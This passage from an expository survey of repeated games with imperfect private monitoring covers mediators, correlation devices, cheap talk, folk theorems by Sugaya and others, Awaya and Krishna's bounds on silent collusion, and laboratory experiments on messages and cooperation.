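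The second condition matters because one player can test what another has observed. Suppose Robinson should monitor Friday but rests instead. Friday's signals do not change, so the first condition holds. But Friday can vary his own behavior and expect Robinson to respond to it later, and if Robinson rested, he does not know how to respond. The players don't need to talk for this, since Robinson can respond through his later actions, provided that these affect what Friday sees.

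Lehrer's theorem, as Hillas and Liu state it, describes all the payoffs that a correlation device can support for such players. These are the payoffs above the minmax level that come from some distribution over action profiles in which no player gains from an undetectable deviation. The theorem requires that each player be able to affect the other's signals. Lehrer also found that a device supports the same payoffs whether it gives private instructions only once, before the game begins, or before every period.

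Lehrer assumed that the actions determine the signals exactly. Hillas and Liu extended the theorem to noisy signals, which required them to consider mixtures of actions as well, like the coin toss between L and M in an earlier example.

In the partner-signal example, shirking raises the probability of a bad signal from 0.2 to 0.5, so neither partner can deviate undetectably. Ann and Ben can therefore use a correlation device to reach every feasible pair of nonnegative payoffs, including 1 each, without sending any messages. This holds only in the limit where they do not discount. In a two-player game, the player who sees the evidence can also act on it, so dispersed evidence is a problem of patience and coordination.

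With three players, the evidence may reach someone who cannot act on it. In the joint project, player 3 knows how often the project failed but cannot pass this on through actions, because players 1 and 2 see nothing. The device has no information about the outcomes either, so it can tell players 1 and 2 when to punish, but the timing cannot depend on whether anybody shirked.

### What a mediator can reach

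Renault and Tomala (2004), in *Communication equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with imperfect monitoring*, describe everything that a mediator can achieve for any number of players who do not discount. Their theorem says that

C = g(P) ∩ JR,

where C is the set of communication equilibrium payoffs, g(P) the payoffs from distributions that leave no profitable undetectable deviation, and JR the set of "jointly rational" payoffs.

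The first part uses the same notion of an undetectable deviation as Lehrer. Let p(a) be the probability with which the mediator recommends the action profile a. Then p belongs to P if, for every player i, every recommendation a_i and every action b_i that player i could undetectably take instead,

Σ p(a_i, a_−i) × [u_i(a_i, a_−i) − u_i(b_i, a_−i)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the others' actions a_−i. As in Rahman's result, a deviation that shows up after only one rare recommendation counts as detectable.

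With two players, JR contains all payoffs above the minmax level, so C is the same set that Lehrer found for correlation devices. A mediator therefore yields the same equilibrium payoffs as a correlation device when two players do not discount and can affect each other's signals.

With three or more players, the mediator may learn that somebody deviated without learning who. It must then hold down the payoffs of all the suspects at once, which may be harder than punishing each alone. Renault and Tomala illustrate this with a game in which players 1 and 2 can each hold back or grab, and player 3, whose payoff is always 0, has three actions. The table gives the payoffs of players 1 and 2.

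| Player 3 | Both hold back | Only player 1 grabs | Only player 2 grabs | Both grab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Favors player 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Favors player 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Players 1 and 2 observe nothing. Player 3 learns whether they chose the same action, but only when watching. Player 3 can hold player 1 or player 2 to a payoff of 0 by favoring the other. Renault and Tomala show that the payoffs of players 1 and 2 add up to at least 1 in every communication equilibrium, although their individual minmax payoffs alone would allow both to get 0.

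To see why, suppose player 1 ignores the mediator and tosses a coin in every period to decide whether to grab. Whenever player 3 watches, the two choices differ half of the time. The same thing happens if player 2 tosses the coin instead. The mediator receives the same reports in both cases, so player 3 spends the same shares of time watching (w), favoring player 1 (f₁) and favoring player 2 (f₂). Player 1 gets at least w/2 + f₁ in the first case, and player 2 gets at least w/2 + f₂ in the second. These add up to w + f₁ + f₂ = 1. Neither player can gain by deviating in equilibrium, so their equilibrium payoffs must add up to at least 1.

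The mediator can reach every feasible payoff that satisfies this condition. If the target is 0.5 for each, it recommends actions that give this average until player 3's report proves a deviation. It then tells player 3 to favor each of the two half of the time, so neither can gain by deviating. Laclau's networks in which two players share all their neighbors cause the same difficulty.

The general definition of JR turns this reasoning into a family of inequalities. Take any weights q_i that are nonnegative and add up to 1. The players with positive weight are the suspects. A payoff vector x is jointly rational if, for all such weights,

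Σ q_i x_i ≥ max over δ of min over a of Σ q_i u_i(δ_i, a).

Here δ contains one deviation plan for each suspect. A plan may be random and may include false reports, but all the plans must give the mediator the same probabilities of reports after every recommendation. The term u_i(δ_i, a) is suspect i's payoff when i follows the plan δ_i and the others play their parts of a. If only one player has positive weight, the inequality reduces to that player's minmax payoff.

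In the joint-project example, players 1 and 2 are also suspects together, but the inequalities add no restriction. If both shirk forever, both get 0, the lowest payoff either can be forced to accept. The mediator can therefore punish both without knowing who shirked, and players who do not discount can each get 1. Identifying the deviator matters in the limit only when the group cannot hold all the suspects to their lowest payoffs at once.

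Sometimes the mediator can make a collective punishment harsher by continuing to read the reports while it punishes. In another of Renault and Tomala's games, players 1 and 2 are the suspects, and player 3 chooses between W and E during the punishment. If player 1 is the deviator, he gains 1 in periods when he obeys and player 3 plays E. If player 2 is the deviator, she gains 1 in periods when she disobeys and player 3 plays W. From player 3's reports, the mediator learns the share λ of periods in which both suspects obey. If player 3 always played W with probability one half, either suspect could get 0.5. By keeping the probability of W close to the observed λ, the mediator holds either suspect to about λ(1 − λ), which is at most 0.25.

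### When the players discount

A punishment can deter players who do not discount future payoffs, however late it comes. In *Perfect communication equilibria in repeated games with imperfect monitoring*, Tomala (2009) proved a folk theorem for players who do discount. A communication equilibrium is perfect if, after every history of the mediator's messages, play from then on is again a communication equilibrium. A perfect equilibrium therefore cannot rely on punishments that players would refuse to carry out when the time came.

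The restriction also makes the equilibria easier to calculate. The payoff vector v belongs to the set of perfect equilibrium payoffs if the mediator can find a lottery over recommendations a and continuation payoffs w(a, m), which may depend on the recommendations and the reports m, such that

v_i = E[(1 − δ) u_i(a) + δ w_i(a, m)]

for every player i, every w(a, m) belongs to the same set, and no player gains by disobeying or misreporting in the current period. The set is the largest bounded one with this property. Economists find it by starting with a set that is too large and repeatedly discarding the payoffs that cannot be supported.

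According to *A Folk Theorem with Virtually Enforceable Actions* (Li, 2012), Tomala's mediator can deter profitable deviations that are undetectable at the target itself, as long as they are detectable under play arbitrarily close to it. Li's example is a principal and an agent in the same position as Robinson and Friday, except that an inspection gives only a noisy signal. To get close to the efficient outcome, the mediator privately tells the principal to inspect 5 percent of the time and the agent to work 90 percent of the time, and punishes both if the principal's report does not fit the agent's instruction.

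In a perfect equilibrium, the mediator needs to keep its messages secret only until the end of each period, since publishing them then would not change the outcomes. Rahman therefore calls this kind of equilibrium public. Even such brief secrecy can raise payoffs a lot. In the partners' game with very short periods, suppose the public signal moves at an average speed of 8 if both work, 5 if one works and 1 if neither does. Sannikov and Skrzypacz had shown that partners who base their play only on public information cannot get more than 1 in total. With Rahman's occasional secret recommendations to shirk, sufficiently patient partners get close to the full total of 2.

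### Replacing the mediator with talk

Few groups have a trustworthy mediator, so it matters whether the players can do its work themselves. The mediator's main advantage over public talk is that it can give one player an instruction that no other player knows. With three players, any two can together give the third such an instruction.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol want Ben to shirk secretly 10 percent of the time. Ann and Carol each choose a digit from 0 to 9 at random and send it to Ben privately. Ben's instruction is to shirk if the sum of the digits ends in 0. Neither Ann nor Carol knows the other's digit, so each believes Ben will shirk with probability 10 percent, whatever digit she sent. Ben cannot influence his own instruction. After he has acted, Ann and Carol announce their digits together with their signals about him, and everyone can check whether the signals fit the instruction.

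A dispute can still arise if Ann announces a different digit from the one she sent. Ben knows that she is lying, but Carol cannot tell whether Ann or Ben is lying. The players can resolve this by keeping records that can be checked later, or by punishing both Ann and Ben when possible. In larger groups, a player can also send copies to several others, and the group can accept the version that most of them report.

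Li summarizes how many players are needed to replace a mediator with cheap talk in one-shot games. Forges showed that four players can reproduce every communication equilibrium by talking among themselves. Elchanan Ben-Porath gave sufficient conditions for three players, under a stricter standard that requires sensible behavior after unexpected events. Dino Gerardi showed that five or more players can reproduce every correlated equilibrium under the same standard.

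Heller, Solan and Tomala prove in *Communication, correlation and cheap-talk in games with public information* that in repeated games where all players have the same information at each point in time, three or more players can reach every communication equilibrium payoff by talking, without a mediator. The result also holds with private signals if the players do not discount and can talk both privately and publicly, for several rounds if necessary.

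Two players cannot hide anything in this way, because each has heard everything that the other was told. Ann knows Ben's instruction if she sends it to him, and she cannot check it if he draws it himself. After any conversation, the only secrets left are those that each player made up alone, so knowing one player's secrets does not help predict the other's. This is why the two drivers could not get more than 4.67 each by talking. Codes can help two players who lack the computing power to break them, but not players with unlimited computing power.

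Two patient players can nevertheless replace the mediator in many repeated games by making choices themselves and reporting them later, instead of following secret instructions. Li proves this for any number of players who talk only in public. This is difficult because a principal who is supposed to inspect 5 percent of the time may not inspect and truthfully report that she did not. If her decisions are independent from period to period, the others must reward her separately for every inspection, and the loss from giving her the right incentives does not shrink however long the relationship lasts.

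Li solves this by giving each player a budget of actions. Over 1,000 periods, the principal must claim to have inspected between 49 and 51 times, and the agent must claim to have worked between 899 and 901 times. At the end, both announce what they did and saw in each period, then compare the principal's evaluations with the agent's account. A principal who inspects too rarely in the first half has to make up for it in the second. A single joint punishment or reward at the end can then motivate her in all periods, as with the block reports described earlier.

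The budget is a range because if the agent had to work exactly 900 times, the principal could predict his last few actions with growing confidence and would not need to monitor them. With a range, the agent can randomize almost independently in each period. The payoff lost in providing incentives vanishes as the block grows and the players become more patient. Li's theorem covers the payoffs inside the set that improves on a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, if every efficient action profile can be approximated by play in which all profitable deviations are detectable.

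A mediator therefore adds the most when the group is small, the players observe little about each other, or they are too impatient for long blocks.

### Secrecy at a fixed discount factor

*Dynamic mediation and moral hazard* (Vong, 2025) finds the best use of a mediator for a given discount factor, rather than in the limit as players become more patient. A worker faces a long sequence of clients, each of whom appears only once and decides whether to hire the worker. Once hired, the worker privately makes an effort or shirks, and everyone sees whether the result is good or bad. The mediator is a firm that commits to a plan for sending private messages to the worker and to each client.

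Because the results are public, the firm has no evidence to pool. Its only advantage is that it can tell the worker something the clients do not know. Suppose a hired worker gets 1 from making an effort and 2 from shirking, while a client expects 1 from effort and −1 from shirking. A bad result has probability 0.2 after effort and 0.5 after shirking. If nobody is hired, everyone gets 0.

Without the firm's messages, clients have to stop hiring the worker for a time after some bad results. The loss from these punishments follows the same formula as in the partner-signal example, so the worker gets at most 0.33, and no client hires him unless δ is at least 0.91. He does not benefit from shirking occasionally, because a client hires him only if he makes an effort with positive probability, so a worker who sometimes shirks must be indifferent between effort and shirking.

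With the firm's messages, the worker can get up to

½ × 0.33 + ½ × 2 = 1.17,

and clients are willing to hire him from a δ of 0.74. The weights of one half come from the clients, who hire only if they think that the worker will make an effort at least half of the time. The firm secretly tells the worker either to make an effort or to shirk. When it tells him to shirk, it ignores the result and leaves his future as it was. When it tells him to make an effort, a bad result lowers his continuation payoff by just enough to deter shirking. He strictly prefers to obey both instructions, so permission to shirk is a real reward, and the prospect of receiving it again makes him more willing to work.

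Secret instructions help only if the worker's future payoff depends on the instruction as well as the result. If the firm treated a bad result the same way after either instruction, the worker would again have to be indifferent between working and shirking.

The best plan changes over time. Vong describes it in terms of the payoff that the firm has promised the worker:

- While the promise is high, the firm uses secret instructions. This is where the relationship begins.
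- At intermediate levels, the clients always hire the worker, and the firm always asks for an effort. Good results raise the promise and bad results lower it.
- At low levels, some clients turn the worker away.

Eventually, an unlucky run of bad results lowers the promise so far that the firm never uses secret instructions again. From then on, its messages are effectively public. It tells the worker and the client either to go ahead, with effort, or not to deal with each other, and public play without private messages could produce the same outcomes.

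The plan always makes the worker better off than without the firm, but it makes the average client better off only if the worker is patient enough. When the firm puts most weight on the worker's payoff, it begins by promising him the maximum, and the first clients then have an expected payoff of 0. Clients gain only after bad results have reduced this promise. If the worker is impatient, the reduction must be so large that clients soon start turning him away.

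Vong proves that even the best plan stays below the efficient payoff by an amount that does not vanish as the worker becomes more patient. The result covers all communication equilibria, including those that are not perfect. Clients must still sometimes refuse to hire the worker to deter shirking, and a client who appears only once cannot be rewarded later for accepting a bad deal today.

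## Whether players can do as well without messages

Whether players can reach higher payoffs with messages than in silence depends on how patient they are and on what their signals reveal.

In the two-period example, silent punishment failed because Ann had no reason to act on a bad signal when she was sure that Ben had worked. Hitoshi Matsushima showed in 1991 that the same problem can arise in games without a last period. If the signals are independent and both partners are certain to work today, Ann learns nothing from her signal about what Ben will do tomorrow, so she faces the same choice after a bad signal as after a good one.

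Matsushima considered players who do not randomize and who behave the same way whenever they face the same choice. If Ann is such a player, she ignores her signal, so Ben loses nothing by shirking, and he shirks. The same argument applies in every later period, so the players must play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every period.

The result depends on this restriction on strategies. If working and shirking tomorrow are equally good for Ann, she can work after a good signal and shirk after a bad one, which can give Ben a reason to keep working.

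### Punishing while indifferent

In 2002, Michele Piccione, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, used this freedom to prove folk theorems without talk for prisoner's dilemmas with nearly perfect signals. Suppose that Ann's and Ben's signals are wrong only 5 percent of the time and that δ = 0.9. Each partner follows the same rule:

- A partner who worked in the last period works again after a good signal. After a bad signal, the partner switches to shirking with probability 0.14.
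- A partner who shirked in the last period shirks again after a bad signal. After a good signal, the partner switches back to working with probability 0.14.

With these probabilities, Ben is indifferent between working and shirking in every period. If Ann is working, his average payoff is 0.944 whether he works or shirks, because shirking gains him 1 today but makes her 12.5 percentage points more likely to stop working. If Ann is shirking, his payoff is 0.056 either way. So he does not need to guess what she has seen, and he is willing to follow the same rule toward her. Such equilibria are called belief-free.

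The rule fails with the partners' original, noisier signals because Ben would prefer Ann's punishment to her cooperation. To keep him indifferent while she works, Ann would have to punish bad signals so heavily that his payoff fell to 0.33. To keep him indifferent while she shirks, she would have to reward good signals, which he produces half the time even when he shirks, and his payoff would be 1.67.

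Matsushima himself found a remedy in 2004 for two players with independent signals, who can judge each other over a long review. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, illustrates the idea with a year of daily signals. If a signal is good with probability 0.6 when the other player cooperates and 0.3 when he defects, a year of cooperation produces about 219 good days and a year of defection about 110. The count for the year is therefore nearly conclusive, even though one day's signal is weak evidence. Because the signals are independent, the player under review cannot learn the count early, as in Compte's blocks.

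Matsushima obtained a folk theorem for the two-player prisoner's dilemma, and *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence* (Yamamoto 2012) extended it to any number of players. Independent signals made cooperation impossible in the 1991 result, but they help the players once they may choose based on a signal when indifferent between actions. Barton's argument about slightly private preferences, which casts doubt on indifferent witnesses, also applies to these punishments.

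### Talking through actions

When signals are correlated, the player under review can estimate the count of good days, as in block reporting. In Sugaya's illustration, a cooperating player rarely has more than, say, 250 good days. The reviewer cannot make rewards or punishments depend on the exact count above that level without punishing honest players too often, so a player who infers that his count is already that high will defect. To prevent this, the two players must agree during the review on when cooperation should stop, although neither can see the other's evidence.

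Kandori called the question of whether a folk theorem holds with general private monitoring "one of the best known long-standing open questions in economic theory". Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, answered it for two players, who need neither talk nor a shared random event. Sugaya (2011), a working paper with the same title, covers any number of players. It shows that they can reach every payoff combination strictly inside the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax payoffs, under four conditions:

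- Each player i has at least twice as many possible signals as all the players together have actions: |S_i| ≥ 2 × Σ_j |A_j|.
- The signal probabilities do not belong to a negligible set of exceptional cases.
- The group can vary each player's payoff separately.
- The discount factor is close enough to 1, and how close depends on the game, the signals and the target payoffs.

By this count, two players with two actions each need eight signals each, although the proof uses only six. Three firms that each choose among ten prices need 60 each. The theorem does not cover the partner-signal example, where each player has only two signals. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the belief-free rule above also uses only two signals.

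The proof first constructs an equilibrium with talk and then replaces the talk with actions. The players divide the game into long phases, and each player begins a phase by choosing either a generous or a harsh plan. With two players, Ann's choice alone determines how well Ben does in that phase. Both plans are equally good for Ann whatever Ben has seen, so she loses nothing by punishing him with the harsh plan in the next phase. When a phase begins, neither player needs to know the other's history, so they cannot fail to coordinate.

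Within a phase they do need to coordinate, so they talk. They announce their plans, play several long rounds and report their histories at the end. Before each round, Ben also announces which action he will take. If that action is wrong given what Ann has seen, she changes her own play to make the announced action his best choice, and she lowers his later payoff for the mistake. He therefore tries to announce the right action, and once the round has begun, he has no reason to keep revising his guess about what she knows.

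The 2012 paper proves a separate theorem for games with talk. It requires individual full rank, which means that for each player, some other player's signals distinguish between all of that player's actions, whatever everyone else does. This condition is weaker than those of the earlier folk theorems with reports. Ann's and Ben's signals satisfy it whether or not they are correlated, so the partners can come close to a payoff of 1 each by talking. The theorem reaches only payoffs above those of a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. As in Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, two players cannot trace a false report to one of them, so both must return to the Nash equilibrium for a long time.

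Players who cannot send messages can communicate through their actions instead. With the partner signals, Ann could announce a generous plan by working for 100 periods and a harsh one by shirking for 100. Ben would expect 20 bad signals if the plan is generous and 50 if it is harsh. If he takes 35 or more to mean a harsh plan, he misreads her less than one time in a thousand. But Ann does not see his count, so neither can be sure what the other believes she said.

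In Sugaya's construction, when a player misreads a message, the player who controls his payoff (the sender, if there are only two players) usually learns from a second signal that an error may have occurred. A player who realizes that he misread a message can therefore be almost certain that the player controlling his payoff knows about the possible error and will not let it lower that payoff.

Players must be very patient to spell out messages. The 100 periods in which Ann sends one word carry 63 percent of the weight of the whole relationship if δ = 0.99, 10 percent if δ = 0.999, and 1 percent if δ = 0.9999. A phase has to be long enough for many such words and for reliable reviews, but short enough that the whole phase hardly matters to the players. The theorem guarantees that some discount factor is high enough but does not give its value.

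### Silence at a fixed discount factor

Awaya and Krishna (2014) keep the discount factor fixed and look for signals that make talk valuable. Their paper, *On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion*, appeared in 2016 as *On Communication and Collusion* and uses Stigler's setting of secret price cuts. Under certain conditions, two firms that talk can earn close to monopoly profits, while in every equilibrium without talk they earn much less.

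In this model, the two firms' sales rise and fall together as long as both keep to the high price. If one firm cuts its price, the sales become less closely related. The other firm may not notice, because its own sales look much the same. The cheating shows up only when the firms compare figures, and the price-cutter cannot hide it, because it can no longer predict from its own sales what the other firm will report.

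Awaya and Krishna's 2019 paper shows this in a prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player privately sees one of two signals, and each signal is equally likely whatever the players do. If both cooperate, their signals agree 98 percent of the time, but if anyone defects, they agree half the time.

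Without talk, neither player's action affects what the other sees, so both always defect, however patient they are. With talk, they can announce their signals every period and cooperate until the first mismatch. A defection raises the probability of a mismatch from 2 to 50 percent, and the defector cannot lower it by misreporting. With δ = 0.8, each player gets 1.85.

When signals reveal a little about actions, silent players can punish a little, and Awaya and Krishna calculate how much. Their measure of monitoring quality, η, is the most that one player's deviation can change the probability of any event in the others' signals. They consider a player who chooses one action and plays it forever. After t periods, the probabilities of the others' private records can differ by at most tη from what they would otherwise have been. Punishment therefore builds up slowly, and with discounting it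 costs the deviator at most

ε = 2 × ‖u‖ × η × δ²/(1 − δ),

where ‖u‖ is the largest payoff in absolute value. If a player would gain more than this by always playing the same action while the others failed to react, the play is not an equilibrium without talk. The payoffs that remain are those of an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over action profiles in which no player gains more than ε by committing in advance to a single action. The bound applies to every equilibrium without talk, including those in which indifferent players carry out punishments.

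Awaya and Krishna apply the bound to the same prisoner's dilemma with three signals, here called low, middle and high. If both players cooperate, each player is equally likely to get any of the three signals, and the two players' signals agree 98 percent of the time. If either player defects, their signals are independent, and each player is 2 percentage points less likely to get the low signal and 2 points more likely to get the middle one. So η = 0.02. The discount factor is 0.8.

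In this game, defecting gains a player 1 in every period in which he would otherwise have cooperated. The bound therefore limits how often players can cooperate without messages, and by Awaya and Krishna's formula they cannot get more than 0.768 each. The formula discounts even today's payoff, and correcting this would raise the limit to 0.96. But the formula also lets a punished defector lose up to 6 per period, when he can lose at most 3. With both corrections, the limit is 0.48.

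With talk, the players report their signals, and the reports determine the probability that cooperation continues:

| Player 1's report | Player 2 reports low | Player 2 reports middle | Player 2 reports high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.74 | 0.985 | 0.74 |
| High | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |

When both players cooperate and report honestly, cooperation continues with probability 0.985. A defector does best to report "middle" whatever he saw, and cooperation then continues with probability 0.83. That difference is enough to deter him, and each player gets 1.887 out of a possible 2.

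The bound weakens as players become more patient, because a small effect on the others' signals can then support a larger total punishment. The corrected bound no longer rules out full cooperation in this game once δ exceeds 0.943. Sugaya's theorem does not settle whether silent players can cooperate fully at such discount factors, because three signals are too few for its conditions. In the game with two signals, silent players cannot cooperate at any discount factor, and Sugaya's conditions fail because each player's signal is equally likely to take either value whatever the players do.

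Awaya (2021), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, finds that players can gain from communicating even when signals are not arbitrarily close to pure noise. Players can change their actions very often, and signals arrive at random moments. In one example, mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1, and defecting against a cooperator gains 1. Each player's signals arrive at a rate of 0.2 when both cooperate, 0.205 when one defects and 0.21 when both do. Signals that only one player receives arrive at a rate of 0.01 when both cooperate and 0.1 otherwise.

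At an interest rate of 5 percent, silent players always defect if they can change their actions often enough, while players who announce their signals can get a payoff of at least 0.889. The shortfall of 0.11 from 1 is the loss from joint punishment when a defection makes bad news ten times as likely. The proof that silent players must defect requires an interest rate above 3 percent, so it does not conflict with Sugaya's theorem about very patient players.

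Awaya and Krishna use a variant of rock–paper–scissors to show that monitoring quality can be zero and players may still do well without messages. Two players get 10 each if they choose the same action. Otherwise the winner gets 11 and the loser gets 0. Each player privately receives a signal that names one of the three actions. The signals agree if the players chose the same action and are independent if they did not. Neither player can affect the probabilities of the other's signals, so η = 0.

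Even so, if δ is at least 3/11, the players can get 10 each forever by playing whichever action the last signal named. A deviation gains 1 today, and the other player cannot detect it, but the deviator no longer knows what the other will play next. Hillas and Liu's second condition excludes the same kind of deviation, because it counts a deviation as undetectable only if the deviator stays as well informed as before. The stage game has only one correlated equilibrium, which gives each player 7, so the bound has to allow for coarse correlated equilibria.

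### When comparing reports does not help

Talk helps in Awaya and Krishna's examples because a defection removes the correlation between the players' signals. They also consider the reverse case, a prisoner's dilemma with two signals in which the signals nearly always agree if both players defect and are independent otherwise. Talk is useless in this game, and both players always defect.

To see why, suppose a player is supposed to cooperate and report honestly. He can instead defect and toss a coin to decide what to report. His reports are then unrelated to the other player's signal, as they would have been if he had cooperated, whatever the other player does. A mediator cannot help, since no recommendation to the other player would expose the deviation. Adding noise to his reports always lets a player hide a correlation, but he cannot create one without knowing what the other player saw.

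Talk can also help when the underlying evidence eventually becomes public. In Spector's *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (2020), firms exchange sales figures that nobody can verify until official data arrive. The early reports let them correct market shares after an unexpected swing in sales instead of starting a price war. Some cartels can then earn profits that would be impossible in any symmetric pure-strategy equilibrium without talk.

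### Limits that hold with or without talk

Some bounds on payoffs hold whether or not the players can talk. *Bounding equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2017) gives an upper bound on the payoffs that two players with private signals can reach at a given discount factor. The bound is what two players could reach at that discount factor if they saw each other's actions perfectly and had a mediator. It holds under a sufficient condition, which Awaya and Krishna describe as a large enough discount factor.

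Perfect monitoring alone would not always give such a bound, because players sometimes benefit from the secrecy that a mediator allows. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, the bound is exact in the sense that players can reach each of these payoffs with some private signals, if they can talk or the signals can change over time.

Since the bound ignores how good the signals are, it cannot show how much messages add. In Awaya and Krishna's game with three signals and δ = 0.8, players who see each other's actions can cooperate fully, so the bound is 2, far above what players can get without messages. *Bounding payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) gives a similar bound for any number of players. That bound is exact if the stage game is concave in the paper's sense.

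*Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) lets patience and signal precision change together, whereas Sugaya's folk theorem only makes players more patient and Awaya and Krishna only make the signals worse. The paper bounds the strength of players' incentives in terms of their patience, the precision of the signals and how much payoffs vary along the path of play. The bound is tight when players become very patient while signals become very imprecise.

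Large groups face a further limit. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, consider signals that reveal little about any one player. They borrow a condition called differential privacy from computer science, where it limits how much a published statistic can reveal about one person's data. For every event E in the signals and every change in one player's action, from a to a′, it requires

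e^(−ε) × P(E|a′) − γ ≤ P(E|a) ≤ e^ε × P(E|a′) + γ.

If ε and γ are small, one player's action hardly changes the probability of anything the group might observe. With stage payoffs between 0 and 1, a deviation can then lower the deviator's expected future by only about δ(ε + γ). In equilibrium, no player can therefore be giving up more than

δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ)

today. If everyone sees the same signal, play in every period must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. If signals are private, it must be close to a correlated equilibrium, because the players' different records can act like a correlation device.

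Suppose 1,000 players see the share of the group that worked, with random noise whose standard deviation is 10 percentage points. One player's choice to work or not changes that share by 0.1 percentage points, which changes the probability of any event by at most 0.004. With δ = 0.9, no player gives up more than 0.036 today. With δ = 0.99, the limit is 0.4, which is too loose to rule out much. In a group of 100,000, the limit is 0.004 even with δ = 0.99.

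The theorem covers repeated games with public or private signals, but it restricts behavior only when one player's influence on the signals is small compared with the players' patience. It usually places little restriction on behavior in small groups. It also excludes games in which one player's action strongly affects another's payoff, because players' payoffs depend on their signals, which would then reveal too much about that action.

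Pai and colleagues' model does not let players send messages, but Awaya and Krishna note that its limit also applies with communication. A player can deviate once and afterwards act and report as if he had obeyed. All the reports depend on the signals, whose probabilities have hardly changed, so his future payoff changes no more than it would without messages. The same argument applies if a mediator collects the reports.

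Talk helps the players in Awaya and Krishna's game because their signals violate this privacy condition, which applies to all the signals jointly, including the deviator's own. A defection barely changes the other player's signal, but it lowers the probability that the two signals agree from 0.98 to about one third. A large group's signals could violate the condition in the same way, for example if each member's signal usually matched the majority's only when that member worked. Comparing reports would then reveal who had shirked in a group of any size.

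## Messages in laboratory games and in cartels

The theorems describe what players could achieve if they found the right equilibrium and trusted each other to follow it. To learn how people use messages in practice, economists have run laboratory experiments in which participants play for money, and have studied the records of illegal cartels.

A laboratory game cannot go on forever, so the computer ends it after each round with a fixed probability. For players who care only about their expected earnings, a game that continues with probability 0.8 is equivalent to an endless game with δ = 0.8. When a game ends, each participant starts another with a new partner.

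Players in these games can send messages about their own actions and plans, or report what they saw of the other player. The theory of private monitoring depends on reports of what players saw, but most experiments have studied talk about actions and plans, which is easier to set up.

### "I meant to cooperate"

Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, had 312 participants play a prisoner's dilemma that continued after each round with probability 7/8. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 4 points in one version and 3 in the other. The computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Both players saw the resulting actions but not each other's choices, so monitoring was public and noisy. About half of the participants had to send a message with each choice, saying which action they had chosen. The table shows the share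 of choices that were cooperative.

| Partner's gain from cooperation | First period, no messages | First period, messages | All periods, no messages | All periods, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 47% | 60% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 points | 39% | 28% | 25% | 21% |

Messages raised cooperation in the version of the game where cooperation was more valuable. In the other version they seem to have lowered it, although only the fall in the first period comes close to statistical significance. Theory predicted no effect in either version, because with public monitoring such messages do not enlarge the set of equilibria in which players use only public information.

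Messages matched the sender's choice 78 percent of the time in the more valuable version and 68 percent in the other. Nearly all the lies came from players who defected and claimed to have cooperated. Players admitted about 60 percent of defections in both versions, so messages were more honest in the more valuable version only because more people cooperated.

Claims of good intentions matter most after a bad outcome, and those claims were usually false. When a player's action came out as defection and the player claimed to have chosen cooperation, the computer had changed the choice only 24 percent of the time in the more valuable version and 8 percent in the other. Partners believed such claims selectively. In the more valuable version, they cooperated after 52 percent of these claims if the other player had cooperated and said so in the previous period, but after only 16 percent if the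 same thing had happened in the previous period too.

Arechar and colleagues think that messages helped in the game where cooperation was more valuable by making it less risky to start cooperating. Even in that game, a player who thinks that half of the others always defect does best to defect too, so having a mostly honest partner matters. In the other game, simple strategies that punish defection could not support cooperation, and players' claims to have cooperated were hard to believe.

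Standard theory gives no reason to expect these messages to be informative, because a defector gains by being believed. They were informative because many people dislike lying or want to be believed later. But the experiment does not show whether players would honestly report bad signals about each other, since both players already saw the same evidence.

### Talking about private signals

Dvorak and Fehrler (2018, journal version 2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, compared perfect, public and private monitoring in one design with 458 participants. The game continued with probability 0.8. On a scale where mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator −2, so the game was close to Ann and Ben's. The signals were independent and much clearer than in Ann and Ben's game: a bad signal had probability 0.1 after cooperation and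 0.9 after defection. By the earlier loss formula, the necessary punishments would lower a payoff of 1 by only 0.125 per round.

Under each kind of monitoring, some pairs could not talk, some could chat freely for two minutes before the first round, and some could also chat for 40 seconds before every later round. The table shows results from the last three of the seven games each participant played.

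| Monitoring | First-round cooperation, no chat | Chat once | Chat every round | Fall in cooperation over 11 rounds, chat once | Chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 38% | 98% | 100% | 9 points | None |
| Public | 28% | 92% | 97% | 36 points | 13 points |
| Private | 43% | 96% | 98% | 36 points | 12 points |

A single conversation got nearly everyone to start by cooperating. With noisy signals, however, cooperation declined unless the players could keep talking. Over all seven games, cooperation under private monitoring fell by 35 points across 11 rounds when players chatted once and by less than 1 point when they chatted every round. In the last three games alone, the difference is smaller and the statistical evidence for it is weaker.

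Dvorak and Fehrler chose payoffs for which an honest equilibrium exists. In an appendix to the published version, they construct one in which a player accused of defecting has to cooperate while the accuser defects, and the accuser's payoff is exactly what it would have been without the accusation. Many participants with private signals did truthfully tell their partners what they had seen, which appears to support the theory.

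But continued talk helped most under public monitoring, where it raised average cooperation by 17 percentage points over a single chat. Those players both saw both signals and had none to report, so much of the benefit must have come from other parts of the conversations, such as promises, apologies and new agreements. Players could mix all of these with reports of signals in free chat, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

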